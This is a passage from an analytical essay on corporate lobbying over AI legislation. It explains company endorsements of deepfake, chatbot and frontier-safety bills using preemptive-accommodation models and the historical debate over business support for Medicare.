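Supporters of the NO FAKES Act in April 2025 included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and IBM, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Act Reintroduced to Support from Both Big Tech and Creators* (2025). OpenAI, IBM, TikTok and Google's YouTube endorsed the revised bill in May 2026, in statements collected by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called protections against the misuse of voice and likeness "critical" as AI tools become more powerful. Spotify also wanted a federal standard but thought the bill still needed work.

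YouTube said that notices from the people depicted help it tell authorised content from harmful fakes. It already let people request the removal of synthetic versions of themselves, and it had nearly two decades of experience with Content ID, its system for managing copyright claims. Much of the work the bill requires would therefore have been familiar. S&P Global reported that NetChoice, a trade group, objected to the platform liability and warned that platforms would remove lawful content.

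### An illustrative calculation

The relevant cost is the cost of doing what the law requires beyond what the company already does. The figures below are illustrative and compare a developer that hosts little user content with a large platform that also builds frontier models.

| | Developer | Platform that also builds models |
|---|---|---|
| Removal law | 2,000 requests × $50, plus $400,000 for a new process = $0.5 million | 1 million requests × $50, of which it already handles 90% = $5 million |
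| Mild frontier rule | $2 million audit + $3 million for staff = $5 million | $5 million |
| Strict frontier rule | $5 million + a 10% chance of a delay costing $1 billion = $105 million | $105 million |

On these figures, the mild frontier rule would cost the developer ten times as much as the removal law, and the strict one 210 times as much. If the developer had yearly revenue of $5 billion, the removal law would cost it 0.01% of revenue, the mild rule 0.1% and the strict rule 2.1%. A company of that size could easily afford the first two.

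The removal law and the mild frontier rule add the same cost for the platform. On cost alone, Google and Meta therefore have little reason to treat the two differently, but good reason to resist the strict rule.

Nearly all of the strict rule's cost comes from the possible delay, which is where Schuck's objection matters. If the chance of a delay were 0.1% instead of 10%, the total would fall from $105 million to $6 million. Two companies could take opposite sides on the same bill just because they disagree about this probability.

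### When the toolmaker pays

A good test of the explanation is to compare laws that target the same harm but impose costs on different parties. X Corp., which Elon Musk controls, signed the letter for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes publishers and makes platforms remove images. Minnesota later banned the "nudification" technology itself, and in July 2026 Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the ban. Who bears the costs explains the difference well, but the lawsuit may also have merit. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, is scathing about Musk but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

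Two federal bills from Senator Dick Durbin differ in a similar way. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the individuals who make or share them, while the AI LEAD Act would make AI developers liable for harm their systems cause. OpenAI has endorsed the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act* quotes Lehane calling it "a way to hold people to account." The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, notes that the DEFIANCE Act puts no liability on AI companies and judges that neither it nor the NO FAKES Act would seriously hinder the development of language models.

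Cost also helps explain why companies oppose harm-prevention bills that would be expensive for them. KOSA threatened features that keep people on Meta's platforms, and AB 1064, which trade associations fought, could have closed off part of the market for companion chatbots. Cost is also consistent with Anthropic's support for SB 53, which mostly required publishing and reporting. However, cost alone doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed SB 53 and then endorsed the stricter SB 315.

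### Why not stay silent?

A low cost removes a company's reason to oppose a law but doesn't give it a reason to campaign for one. A company that would lose $0.5 million a year from a law and gain nothing should say nothing, as Anthropic may have done with the harm bills. Others did much more. YouTube, for example, worked with the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act and with the music and film industries to build agreement on the bill.

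A low cost does explain why even a weak motive could be enough. If an endorsement raises a law's chance of passing by five percentage points, endorsing the strict frontier rule has an expected cost of $5.25 million a year for the developer in the calculation. Endorsing the removal law has an expected cost of $25,000 a year, which almost any benefit would outweigh.

Supporting such a rule may improve a company's reputation. Senators thank endorsers in press releases, and the companies get to describe their own safety work. Platforms that have hosted intimate deepfakes have the most reputational damage to repair, which fits the list of companies that backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. This may also help explain Anthropic's silence, since few people associate the company with deepfakes. But a senator's press release reaches few voters, so any gain may come mainly from goodwill in Congress.

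The other possibility is that these companies' executives agree that the harm should be illegal. Theories of strategy usually give this explanation too little weight. More than 185 organisations and individual survivors signed a separate letter supporting the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Few people disagree with them, and it would be surprising if technology executives did. Some companies, including Meta with its removal services, had also acted before any federal law required them to.

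Sincere agreement explains less well why companies prefer laws that punish users. Executives may honestly believe that people, not tools, are responsible for misuse. Reason defends this principle by comparing AI to firearms, whose makers are not to blame for murders. But the principle also saves AI companies money, so their support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act can't show which matters more. OpenAI's support for AB 3211 is better evidence because that bill would have put a duty on the toolmakers themselves. Attaching provenance data is cheap for a company that already labels its output, so OpenAI's position on the bill followed its costs more closely than the principle.

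## Accepting a mild rule to forestall a stricter one

A company has a reason to campaign for a law that costs it little if that law makes a costlier one less likely. This strategy is called preemptive accommodation. European PVC makers used it when they promoted self-regulation while much tougher rules were under discussion. Economists developed the idea to explain voluntary steps, such as cutting pollution more than the law requires, so it needs some adjustment to explain support for a law.

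### Why citizens organise, and how a company can stop them

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled a contest between polluting companies and the citizens who would benefit from less pollution. It has three stages:

1. The companies choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. Citizens see the cuts and decide whether to organise for regulation. Organising is costly, because people have to learn about the problem, find allies and pay for a campaign.
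3. If citizens organise, they and the companies lobby the government, which sets a binding rule. Otherwise the voluntary cuts stand.

The companies can work out in advance how citizens will react. In a simplified version of the model, citizens organise if

p × [B(s) − B(v)] > k

Here v is the company's voluntary restraint, s is the restraint a strict rule would require, and B is what citizens gain from a given amount of restraint. The chance that a campaign succeeds is p, and the cost of organising it is k. The bracketed term is what citizens would still gain from a strict rule after the company has acted, so more voluntary restraint makes a campaign less worthwhile.

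The company doesn't have to give citizens everything they want. It only has to make a campaign a bad use of their money, so it increases v until the two sides are equal and then stops:

p × [B(s) − B(v)] = k

A company will accept a mild rule to forestall a stricter one only if it expects this to cost less than fighting. The condition is C(v) < p × C(s) + L, where C(v) is the cost of complying with the mild rule, C(s) is the cost of complying with the stricter one, p is the probability that the stricter rule passes even if the company fights it, and L is what the company would spend on lobbying.

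Suppose a strict rule would demand 10 units of restraint, each worth $10 million to citizens. Each unit costs the company more than the one before. Ignoring lobbying, its total cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of units, so 4 units cost $16 million and 10 cost $100 million. Citizens can organise a campaign for the strict rule for $30 million, with a 50% chance of success. If the company does nothing, the campaign's expected benefit is $50 million, so they organise. If the company offers 4 units, the strict rule would add only $60 million in benefits. The campaign's expected benefit falls to $30 million, which only covers its cost, so citizens no longer gain by organising.

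| Situation | Cost of organising | Chance of success | Restraint needed | Cost of restraint | Expected cost of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 million | 50% | 4 units | $16 million | $50 million |
| Organising gets cheaper | $15 million | 50% | 7 units | $49 million | $50 million |
| Organising gets cheaper still | $10 million | 50% | 8 units | $64 million | $50 million |
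| Campaign more likely to succeed | $30 million | 75% | 6 units | $36 million | $75 million |

A stronger threat calls for more restraint, as Maxwell and his co-authors argue. But in the third row, the company would have to give up so much that it does better to fight and hope to win. Accommodation therefore makes most sense against opponents who are strong enough to be dangerous but will accept much less than they want.

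Citizens can also benefit. At the starting point they get $40 million in benefits without spending anything, compared with an expected $20 million after costs from campaigning against a company that had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves everyone better off, because nobody pays for a political fight. Egorov and Harstad (2017) are less optimistic. In their model, which plays out over time and includes boycotts, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent public regulation, which benefits the companies and harms the activists.

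### The test on toxic chemicals

Maxwell and his co-authors tested their main prediction on releases of toxic chemicals in American states between 1988 and 1992, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of what factories report releasing. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that people who already belong to such groups can organise more easily. Companies reduced their releases more where membership was higher, as they had predicted.

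Membership is an imperfect measure of threat, however. A state with many conservationists probably also has more customers, employees and managers who dislike pollution, and they could push a company to clean up even without the threat of a law. The test also covers only the companies' half of the model. It shows that companies did more where the threat was greater, but not that citizens then asked for less.

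### How voters, activists and officials respond to voluntary action

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the half of this argument that concerns citizens in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental regulation. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

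The researchers asked people how strongly they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary commitment that companies might make and asked again. The commitments varied in depth (for example, making plastic containers with 30% or 70% recycled content) and in breadth (half or all of the companies in the industry taking part).

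Fairly modest offers reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. To estimate what this would mean politically, the researchers simulated contests in which the groups had different amounts of power. Malhotra (2019) reports how often the side that wanted regulation prevailed:

| What companies did | Share of simulated cases in which the pro-regulation side prevailed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
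| Broad and shallow action | 16% |
| Broad and deep action | 4% |

Shallow action by the whole industry achieved more than four-fifths of the reduction that deep action did, presumably at a much lower cost. How many companies took part mattered more than how much each one did. Malhotra suggests that people may see an industry-wide scheme as a true substitute for regulation, and concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work.

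The percentages come from simulations based on survey answers, so they do not measure how often voluntary action stops a real law. Malhotra cites the e-cigarette maker JUUL's decision to restrict shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours as an attempt to avoid harsher rules, but the Food and Drug Administration moved against most flavoured cartridges anyway in January 2020. People in an experiment also respond to the researchers' description of an offer, while in a real dispute campaign groups will describe the same offer as a sham.

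### When the concession is a law

A law is both more useful to companies than a voluntary promise and more dangerous. Its main advantage is that it binds every company it covers. In a voluntary scheme, each company would prefer its competitors to make the sacrifice, and a scheme that half the industry ignores does little to reduce demand for regulation. A mild law is what the experiments call broad and shallow, because everyone takes part but each company gives up little. That combination was nearly as effective as broad and deep.

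A company can also abandon a promise once the threat has passed, but it can't repeal a law. Citizens therefore have more reason to trust a law, and the company has more reason to be careful about accepting one.

The company also loses control over the terms. In the model, it chooses exactly how much restraint to offer, but a bill's content depends on legislators, competitors, campaigners and the governor. The company can only offer to drop its opposition or give its support in return for amendments. Even then, it may end up with both the mild law and the strict one.

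Finally, the model is about keeping citizens from organising, but a bill usually appears after they have organised. By then, the company has to convince the people who vote on bills and sign them that the mild law makes the strict one unnecessary.

A company's calculation about a law can be written as

(q₀ − q₁) × S > M

where q₀ is the chance of the strict law if the mild one fails, q₁ is the chance of the strict law if the mild one passes, S is what the strict law would cost the company, and M is what the mild one would cost. If the strict law would cost $100 million and the mild one $10 million, the mild law has to lower the strict law's chances by more than ten percentage points to be worth supporting for this reason alone.

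### Two chatbot bills in California

The clearest example in AI legislation comes from California, where two bills on companion chatbots reached the governor together in 2025. Press reports and lawsuits had alleged that chatbots helped young users take their own lives or engaged them in sexual role play. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) follows the lobbying on both bills.

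State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 covered users of all ages and relied mainly on disclosure and safety procedures. One requirement, as CalMatters (2025) described it, was to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thoughts. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 covered only children but was much stricter, and could have kept a chatbot away from them because of what it might do.

Trade associations at first opposed both bills. They then won changes to SB 243, and several of them came to support it as the alternative to AB 1064. Child safety groups moved the other way:

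| Group | SB 243 at first | SB 243 as passed | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, a technology trade association | Opposed | Supported | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress, funded by Google, Apple and Amazon among others | Opposed | Supported | Opposed |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups | Opposed | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |
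| Common Sense Media, a child safety group | Supported | Withdrew support | Supported |

According to the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, amendments to SB 243 removed third-party audits, exempted products such as video games and smart speakers, and delayed the deadline for companies to comply. The group said the bill now "set the lowest possible bar", and both it and Common Sense Media withdrew their support days before the final vote. The head of the Chamber of Progress, by contrast, called the bill "practical, targeted, and workable".

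California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew, warning that the weakened bill could "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". The branch feared the effect that preemptive accommodation is supposed to have, because parents who think the law already protects their children will not campaign for another one.

The industry's most visible spending was on attacking AB 1064. Over three months, the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital ads about California politics, more than two dozen of which targeted the bill. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against it. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 in state lobbying and CCIA reported $60,000, compared with $94,000 for Common Sense Media. Those lobbying totals also cover many other bills.

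AB 1064 was also amended, but the associations still opposed it. In a September 19 letter asking the governor for a veto, CCIA (2025) and its co-signers said the amendments were welcome and had generally improved the bill, but that many of their concerns remained. CCIA's state policy manager objected to "subjective" standards in the bill, such as a limit on chatbots that put agreeing with users above accuracy, because these could expose companies to many lawsuits.

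The legislature passed both bills, whose authors supported each other's proposals and hoped Governor Gavin Newsom would sign both. On October 13, 2025, he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes his main reason, that AB 1064 was so broad it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Trade associations had made the same argument. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* reports that the veto statement also said SB 243 would provide the necessary protections.

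### How well the theory explains the chatbot case

Researchers often have to infer that a mild rule took the place of a strict one. The veto statement is unusually direct evidence, because the person who vetoed the strict rule cited the mild one as a reason.

SB 243 may not have caused the veto of AB 1064. Newsom's objection that AB 1064 was too broad would have applied without SB 243, and he had vetoed SB 1047 the year before after strong industry opposition. SB 243 may only have made an unpopular veto easier to defend. The legislature passed both bills, so if the mild one replaced the strict one, it did so only when Newsom decided which to sign.

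The strategy may not have been entirely the associations' own, either. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that the governor's office had been consulted on the late amendments to SB 243. Newsom may have wanted a moderate bill to sign, and the associations may have supported it because they expected him to sign it. Backing a bill that is going to become law anyway is a different strategy from backing one to forestall a stricter rule, even if the endorsement looks the same.

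TechNet's position is hard to explain with this theory, because it faced the same strict bill as CCIA but never accepted the mild one. In September 2025, before the governor had decided on either bill, TechNet said that SB 243 set "clearer rules" than AB 1064 but still raised concerns. Newsom then vetoed AB 1064, which was what TechNet wanted most, and TechNet thanked him and said it looked forward to "a more balanced approach". When other associations are already offering a concession, one that refuses can benefit from the result without giving anything up. The free-riding that weakens voluntary schemes can therefore also occur in lobbying, even though the resulting law binds everyone.

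These are the positions of associations, and they are weak evidence of what individual companies thought. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were members of TechNet, which opposed both bills, while Google helped fund the Chamber of Progress, which supported SB 243.

Demand for a stricter law also continued. Common Sense Media planned to try again the next year, and Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan was open to talks with the governor about a bill that would make AI for children "safe by design". Newsom had promised to work in 2026 on a children's AI bill that would build on SB 243.

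He signed one on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the law, SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan co-wrote. It limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the parents, and companies that fail to act could be held liable. OpenAI supported the bill.

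SB 243 had therefore held off a stricter law for eleven months at most. Even that delay may have been valuable to companies in a fast-growing market. They may also have benefited because the later law regulates how children use chatbots, whereas AB 1064 would have kept many chatbots away from children altogether. These gains count as a success for the strategy only if SB 243 produced them, and Newsom might have vetoed AB 1064 and signed much the same law in 2026 without it.

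### Mild laws on a different harm

The theory depends on the mild rule reducing demand for the strict one. That was plausible in California because the milder bill, SB 243, and the stricter one, AB 1064, dealt with the same harm to the same children. Someone worried about chatbots and suicide could reasonably think SB 243 had dealt with part of the problem, so AB 1064 would add less.

A deepfake law does not reduce the danger that a frontier rule addresses. Even if the law works well, someone who fears that an AI model could help build a biological weapon has as much reason to want safety testing as before. In the model's terms, the deepfake law adds nothing to B(v), because the restraint it requires has no value against that risk. The gain from the strict rule is therefore unchanged, and the deepfake law can forestall a frontier rule only through p or k, by making that rule harder to pass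 or harder to campaign for.

A mild rule could forestall a stricter one if the legislature runs out of time to pass both. This is most likely in Congress, where a backlog of AI bills had built up by September 2026. If leaders allow only one AI vote before the session ends, a popular deepfake bill could take the place of a frontier rule. California has shown little sign of this problem. Its legislature passed SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064 in the same session. *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm O'Melveny, lists several other AI laws that Newsom signed in the same week as SB 243, including protections against deepfake pornography.

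Legislators' attention could run short even when the legislature has enough time. Only a few legislators and their staff know enough about AI to negotiate a technical bill, and they can't spend the same month on both watermarks and safety audits. This shortage would matter most in a small legislature with few staff. It probably mattered less in California, where Bauer-Kahan and others could work on different AI bills at the same time.

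Legislators might also lose the will to act. Voters who are uneasy about AI in general may not distinguish between a deepfake law and a frontier rule, so a politician who has passed a deepfake law can claim to have acted on AI. A governor may also want to look balanced by signing some bills and vetoing others. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), the California Governor's Office's announcement of the October signings, called the state "a national leader in both safeguarding kids and encouraging innovation". But if Newsom was balancing one kind of AI law against the other in 2025, his choices did not support the theory, because he signed SB 53, the frontier rule, about two weeks before he vetoed AB 1064, the harm bill.

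To test whether the public treats AI as one issue, researchers could tell some people that a deepfake law had just passed, tell others nothing, and ask both groups how strongly they supported mandatory safety tests. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues can't settle this question, because the voluntary step and the strict rule in their packaging example both concerned plastic waste.

Even a very small effect could justify an endorsement, though. In the earlier illustrative figures, a removal law would pay for itself for a developer that hosts little user content if it lowered the chance of a strict frontier rule by about half a percentage point. The large platform would need a reduction of nearly five points. A count of a few dozen bills couldn't detect an effect of half a point, so for companies like OpenAI the theory is hard to rule out but also has little evidence to support it. Companies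 can also support harm laws in exchange for federal preemption, which would block state frontier rules directly and doesn't depend on limited attention.

The same-harm condition is a reason to look elsewhere for preemptive accommodation. For a company that wanted to forestall another SB 1047, the obvious concession was to support SB 53, a much lighter rule aimed at the same catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported SB 53, but it had also come close to endorsing SB 1047, so it was not clearly trying to avoid a strict law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had more reason to accommodate, but it opposed SB 53 as well. It may have thought the veto of SB 1047 had removed the threat for the time being. That would be consistent with the theory, but confirming it would require independent evidence of what OpenAI expected.

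### When a mild law leads to a stricter one

A mild law can also make a strict one more likely. Padilla, who had accepted the cuts to SB 243, said its safeguards would become "the bedrock for further regulation". He reasoned that a bill protects nobody until it becomes law, so a weak law is a better start than a strong bill that fails.

A first law can make a second one easier to pass. Legislators no longer have to agree on whether the state should regulate the product at all, and they can amend existing definitions instead of writing new ones. Groups that worked together on the first bill already know each other. Companies that already detect suicidal messages will spend less to add a parental alert, so they have less reason to fight a law that requires one. If the first law makes companies report what happens on their products, the reports may contain evidence of problems that nobody outside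 the companies knew about.

Experimental evidence also supports this possibility. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied how public support for a law changes when companies adopt the practice it would require, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. Their two studies found that an announced change could increase support for legislation, rather than reduce it by making people think companies were handling the problem. A likely reason is that adopting a practice shows that it is affordable and acceptable.

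This conflicts less than it seems to with the results on voluntary environmental programmes, because the studies asked about different kinds of rules. Malhotra and his co-authors offered people a weak step and asked about a much stricter rule, while Dana and Nadler asked about a law requiring the practice companies had already adopted. A company that makes 30% of its packaging from recycled plastic may weaken the case for banning plastic packaging but strengthen the case for requiring every company to use 30%. The danger for a company is that legislators then raise the requirement a little at a time, with each increase looking modest compared with the law already in force.

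This is the precipitation risk that Drahos found among oil and gas companies, which feared that q₁ would be higher than q₀. A company in that position would pay for the mild law and also make the strict one more likely, so it should oppose both. TechNet's refusal to support SB 243 would make sense on this view.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much time has passed. SB 243 gave Newsom a reason to reject AB 1064 when he was deciding on both chatbot bills, but a year later it was a law that legislators could build on. A company that expects to sell chatbots for decades should give more weight to the later effect than a company trying to get through its next product launch.

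If the later effect is stronger, a deepfake law could also make frontier rules easier to pass by giving legislators experience with AI and building trust among the groups that campaign on it. Those benefits are likely to be weak across such different subjects, since defining an intimate image doesn't help legislators write safety audit requirements. They are stronger among frontier rules, as when SB 53 became the model for Illinois's stricter SB 315. Supporters of SB 53 who hoped it would be the final law on frontier safety were wrong within a year, although its text did limit how far the Illinois bill departed from it.

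## Support given when a law is likely to pass anyway

Preemptive accommodation makes sense only while a company can still stop the stricter law. When some law is almost certain to pass, the company can at best influence what the law requires. Lawmakers have little reason to accept amendments from a company that will oppose the bill whatever it contains. The company may therefore offer its support, even though it would prefer no law.

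### A choice among the options that are left

When a law is likely to pass anyway, an endorsement may show only the best outcome the company thinks it can still get. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) call this a strategic or induced preference, and they call the difficulty it creates for researchers the "problem of preferences".

They illustrate the problem with two actors and six possible policies on a line, ordered from left to right as A0, A1, A2, B2, B1, B0. Actor A's favourite is A0, at the left end, and Actor B's is B0, at the right end.

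Suppose a company wants no rule, a campaign group wants a very strict one, and the legislature is choosing between two bills. The company will support the weaker bill because it is closer to no rule. If that bill passes, the company has endorsed the winning bill and got the version it asked for. But the outcome it wanted most, no rule, had left the agenda before the vote, so a researcher who looked only at the vote might overestimate the company's power. The more important question is why only those two bills remained.

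Hacker and Pierson also warn against treating what companies say after a law takes effect as evidence of what they wanted before. By then they may have given up fighting it, won softer enforcement or changed their minds, and the companies it hurt most may have closed.

Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, criticises scholars of American climate policy for assuming that companies preferred market-based rules to the status quo. A company may prefer a market in emission permits to a stricter alternative and still prefer no new rule to either.

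### Why political actors misstate what they want

*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) gives four reasons a politician, company or interest group might take a position that differs from its real preference. Two of the paper's examples involve the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance in the United States.

| Reason | What the actor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
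| To improve a likely outcome | Supports a policy it dislikes because something worse would otherwise pass | Drug companies backed the Affordable Care Act in return for concessions, though many apparently preferred no act |
| To gain access | Supports a policy or politician in order to get a hearing | Corporate and other campaign committees give more to whichever party controls Congress |
| To shape later politics | Accepts a policy it would not otherwise choose because of its long-term political effects | Supporters of Social Security funded it with a payroll tax so that a broad group of workers would defend it |
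| To win more concessions | Opposes a policy that it would accept | Liberal Democrats threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act unless it included a public insurance option |

A company that opposes a bill to get better terms can look more hostile to it than it is. In California, a company that registers as "oppose unless amended" may dislike the bill, or may be content with it but hope for better terms. Opposition is therefore no more reliable than support as a guide to what a company wants.

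### Business groups and Medicare

Broockman's main case is Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. He used internal minutes, bulletins and testimony to trace the positions of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and the Chamber of Commerce, the two most prominent business lobbies in Washington at the time.

In 1960, supporters of Medicare were gaining strength in Congress. The American Medical Association, which represented doctors, joined business groups in backing a smaller programme called Kerr-Mills, which paid for medical aid to the elderly poor through the states. They hoped it would reduce demand for Medicare. Congress passed Kerr-Mills, but unions and other liberal groups kept campaigning for the larger programme.

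For the next four years Medicare's supporters lacked the votes, and the NAM and the Chamber opposed it in any form. It would have raised taxes, partly at employers' expense. The groups told Congress in January 1964 that more than 90% of elderly people already had some health protection, though Broockman puts the share with any health insurance at 38%. The NAM was just as hostile in private. Minutes of a May 1963 committee meeting record a view that the issue "cannot logically be discussed on the merits". The NAM campaigned harder as Medicare became more popular, and in September 1964 it told its field staff to get businesses to contact every member of the House.

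The Democrats won a landslide two months later. Their majority on the House Ways and Means Committee, which had blocked Medicare, grew from 15–10 to 17–8. In late November the NAM told a meeting of corporate leaders that only two of the committee's members could be relied on to oppose the programme.

Both business groups then changed what they said in public:

| Speaker | Before the election | After the election |
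|---|---|---|
| Karl Schlotterbeck, Chamber of Commerce | "We do not need social security medicine" (January 1964) | Some retired people have trouble paying for care, and larger cash benefits are the best way to help them (May 1965) |
| Leslie Dikovics, Council of State Chambers of Commerce | A "substantial portion of the aged are already covered" (January 1964) | Elderly people who cannot afford care should receive "full and complete medical care" (May 1965) |
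| NAM | The government should leave the field to private insurance (January 1964) | Members should back a Republican alternative to the administration's plan (November 1964) |

John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the committee, proposed the Republican alternative, which would have let elderly people buy federal insurance for doctors' visits as well as hospital care. The administration's bill covered mainly hospital care, but it was compulsory and funded by a payroll tax. The NAM reasoned that if Medicare was inevitable, backing Byrnes would "at least" let its members argue for separate financing.

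The NAM still opposed a federal programme in 1965, although the statements from that year, read alone, might suggest that business had come to want one. It was telling its members not to surrender, and in February it asked them to write to the House against Medicare. According to Broockman, the NAM's own poll that January had found members almost unanimously opposed to the programme in any form.

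Byrnes's papers show a similar change, but in smaller steps. In 1962 he said that nothing new was needed. In late 1963 he wanted to expand Kerr-Mills. In spring 1964 he wanted to raise Social Security benefits slightly, and that autumn he favored tax relief for private insurance. He proposed a federal insurance plan only after the election. Each time, he offered roughly what he thought would hold off something larger, and in January 1965 he told fellow Republicans that "opposition to Medicare is not enough".

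A year earlier, when Medicare could still be stopped, his office had worried about offering too much. When some Republicans introduced bills that went beyond Kerr-Mills, an aide rebuked them because this was "at least an implied admission that existing laws are inadequate". This was the precipitation risk that Drahos describes. After the election, the risk was much smaller because Medicare was likely to pass anyway.

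Supporters of the alternatives had tried to limit the programme but helped to make it much larger. In March 1965 the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, unexpectedly combined the administration's hospital insurance, Byrnes's plan and an AMA-backed plan for the poor in a single bill. The AMA had spent more than $900,000 on advertising to argue that the administration's bill did too little, so it was in a weak position to object when Mills added more. Byrnes's plan became Part B of Medicare, which covers doctors' services, and the AMA's became Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Republicans tried to replace the combined bill with Byrnes's plan alone but lost by 45 votes.

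Broockman also compares what Mills told different audiences. In November 1965 Mills toured chambers of commerce in Arkansas and took credit for many new laws, but not for Medicare, the most famous of them. He had spoken about it more readily to Kiwanis and Lions clubs, which Broockman treats as audiences of elderly people. That comparison is less convincing than the others, because these service clubs also attract local businesspeople.

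### Did some companies really want Medicare?

Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, rejects much of this account. He argues that business was deeply divided over Medicare and that many large corporations genuinely supported it. He thinks scholars too readily infer what businesses thought from the official positions of national associations, then dismiss companies' support for moderate reforms as camouflage.

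Swenson and Broockman had already disagreed about a letter to Byrnes from M. E. Feary, who supervised employee benefits at the NAM. In the letter, written in February 1965, Feary listed five features of Byrnes's plan that industry could strongly support. Swenson cited it in 2006 as a sign that business interests had changed. Broockman replied that all five points compared the plan with the administration's bill rather than with having no programme, so they did not show that industry wanted a programme at all.

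Swenson answers that Feary was not giving the NAM's official position. Feary's wording in the letter, "I personally believe", supports this, so the letter is poor evidence about the association however one reads it. But the evidence that the NAM switched to Byrnes's plan doesn't depend on the letter, because the minutes from November 1964 also record the switch.

The more serious objection is that the NAM may not have represented business. Swenson cites business writers who had doubted for years that it did, including the writer of a 1951 Forbes article called "The NAM Would Do Better Dead". Many of the trade groups he lists as testifying or writing against Medicare represented restaurants, hotels and shops. Some large manufacturers, by contrast, already paid for their retired workers' health insurance, and Medicare would take over part of the bill. One of his sources, from the United Auto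 Workers' files, concerns how much the three big American carmakers might save.

Swenson also argues that scholars can mistake strategic opposition for sincere opposition. In 2009, health insurers secretly paid for the Chamber of Commerce's advertisements against health reform. The bill then in the Senate had weak penalties for people who did not buy insurance and subsidies that the insurers considered too small. Swenson believes the insurers were pressing for a better bill and did not necessarily want to block reform.

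He also objects, less persuasively, that fear of a worse alternative can't explain why the associations changed their position, because nothing worse than Medicare was under consideration. But the associations were promoting Byrnes's plan and larger cash benefits, so for them the administration's bill was the worse alternative.

According to the *Editor's Introduction* (2019), the dispute continued in a 2019 forum in *Studies in American Political Development*, the journal that had published both articles. In *Business Interests and the Shape of the U.S. Welfare State*, Chapin (2019) agrees with Swenson that business was not a uniform group and that associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. Chapin also cites an insurance executive's 1992 estimate that handling Medicare claims brought the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans about $200 million a year. Because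 the estimate came so long after Medicare was enacted, it is the kind of evidence that Hacker and Pierson advise researchers not to read back into the past.

Broockman acknowledged in 2012 that the NAM and the Chamber did not necessarily speak for every business. He noted that the archives record no other business group nearly as active on Medicare, and that the NAM's members agreed with its position. But his poll covered members of an association already known for its hostility to such programmes, so it can't show what other companies thought.

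Both scholars may be right about different parts of business. Broockman's evidence about the associations is strong because the NAM's minutes record why it changed its approach. He has much less evidence about individual corporations. Swenson shows why some of them stood to gain, but a possible saving for carmakers does not prove that they wanted the law.

### How to tell strategic support from sincere support

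Broockman proposes comparing an actor's statements over time, across audiences and at different levels of threat. A sincere supporter's statements should stay much the same, while a strategic supporter's should change with the circumstances. Statements made when a law is about to pass are the least informative, because both kinds of supporter will endorse it at that point. For Medicare, the most useful evidence came from just before the 1964 election.

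He considers two other methods and finds both inadequate. The first is to work out an actor's interests in advance and treat those as its real preferences. This is difficult because experts disagree about what is good for a company, and its managers may disagree with all of them. The second is to assume that whoever first proposes a policy wants it. Medicare's opponents are a counterexample, because they proposed or promoted Kerr-Mills, Part B and the plan that became Medicaid, and by his account they wanted none of them.

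Oude Nijhuis (2019), in *Explaining Employer Support for Welfare State Development in The Netherlands*, ran a similar test on Dutch employers, whom many historians had considered broadly supportive of the welfare state. He read the internal records of the main employers' associations to see when they gave their support. If they had truly wanted social insurance, they should have proposed it themselves before a parliamentary majority favoured it. He found that they generally gave active support to prevent more costly alternatives, and found no evidence that they expected social insurance to benefit them economically. The Medicare case is therefore not unique, although the Dutch evidence also concerns associations.

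The test works best when the threat changes and little else does. The 1964 election came close to this. Broockman points out that no sudden economic change between 1964 and 1965 could have given business a new interest in Medicare. AI companies change much faster. Between opposing one bill and endorsing the next, a company may have released several new models, hired a safety team or started paying for outside audits. A law that requires audits would then cost it less, so the company's support may have become sincere while the threat was also growing.

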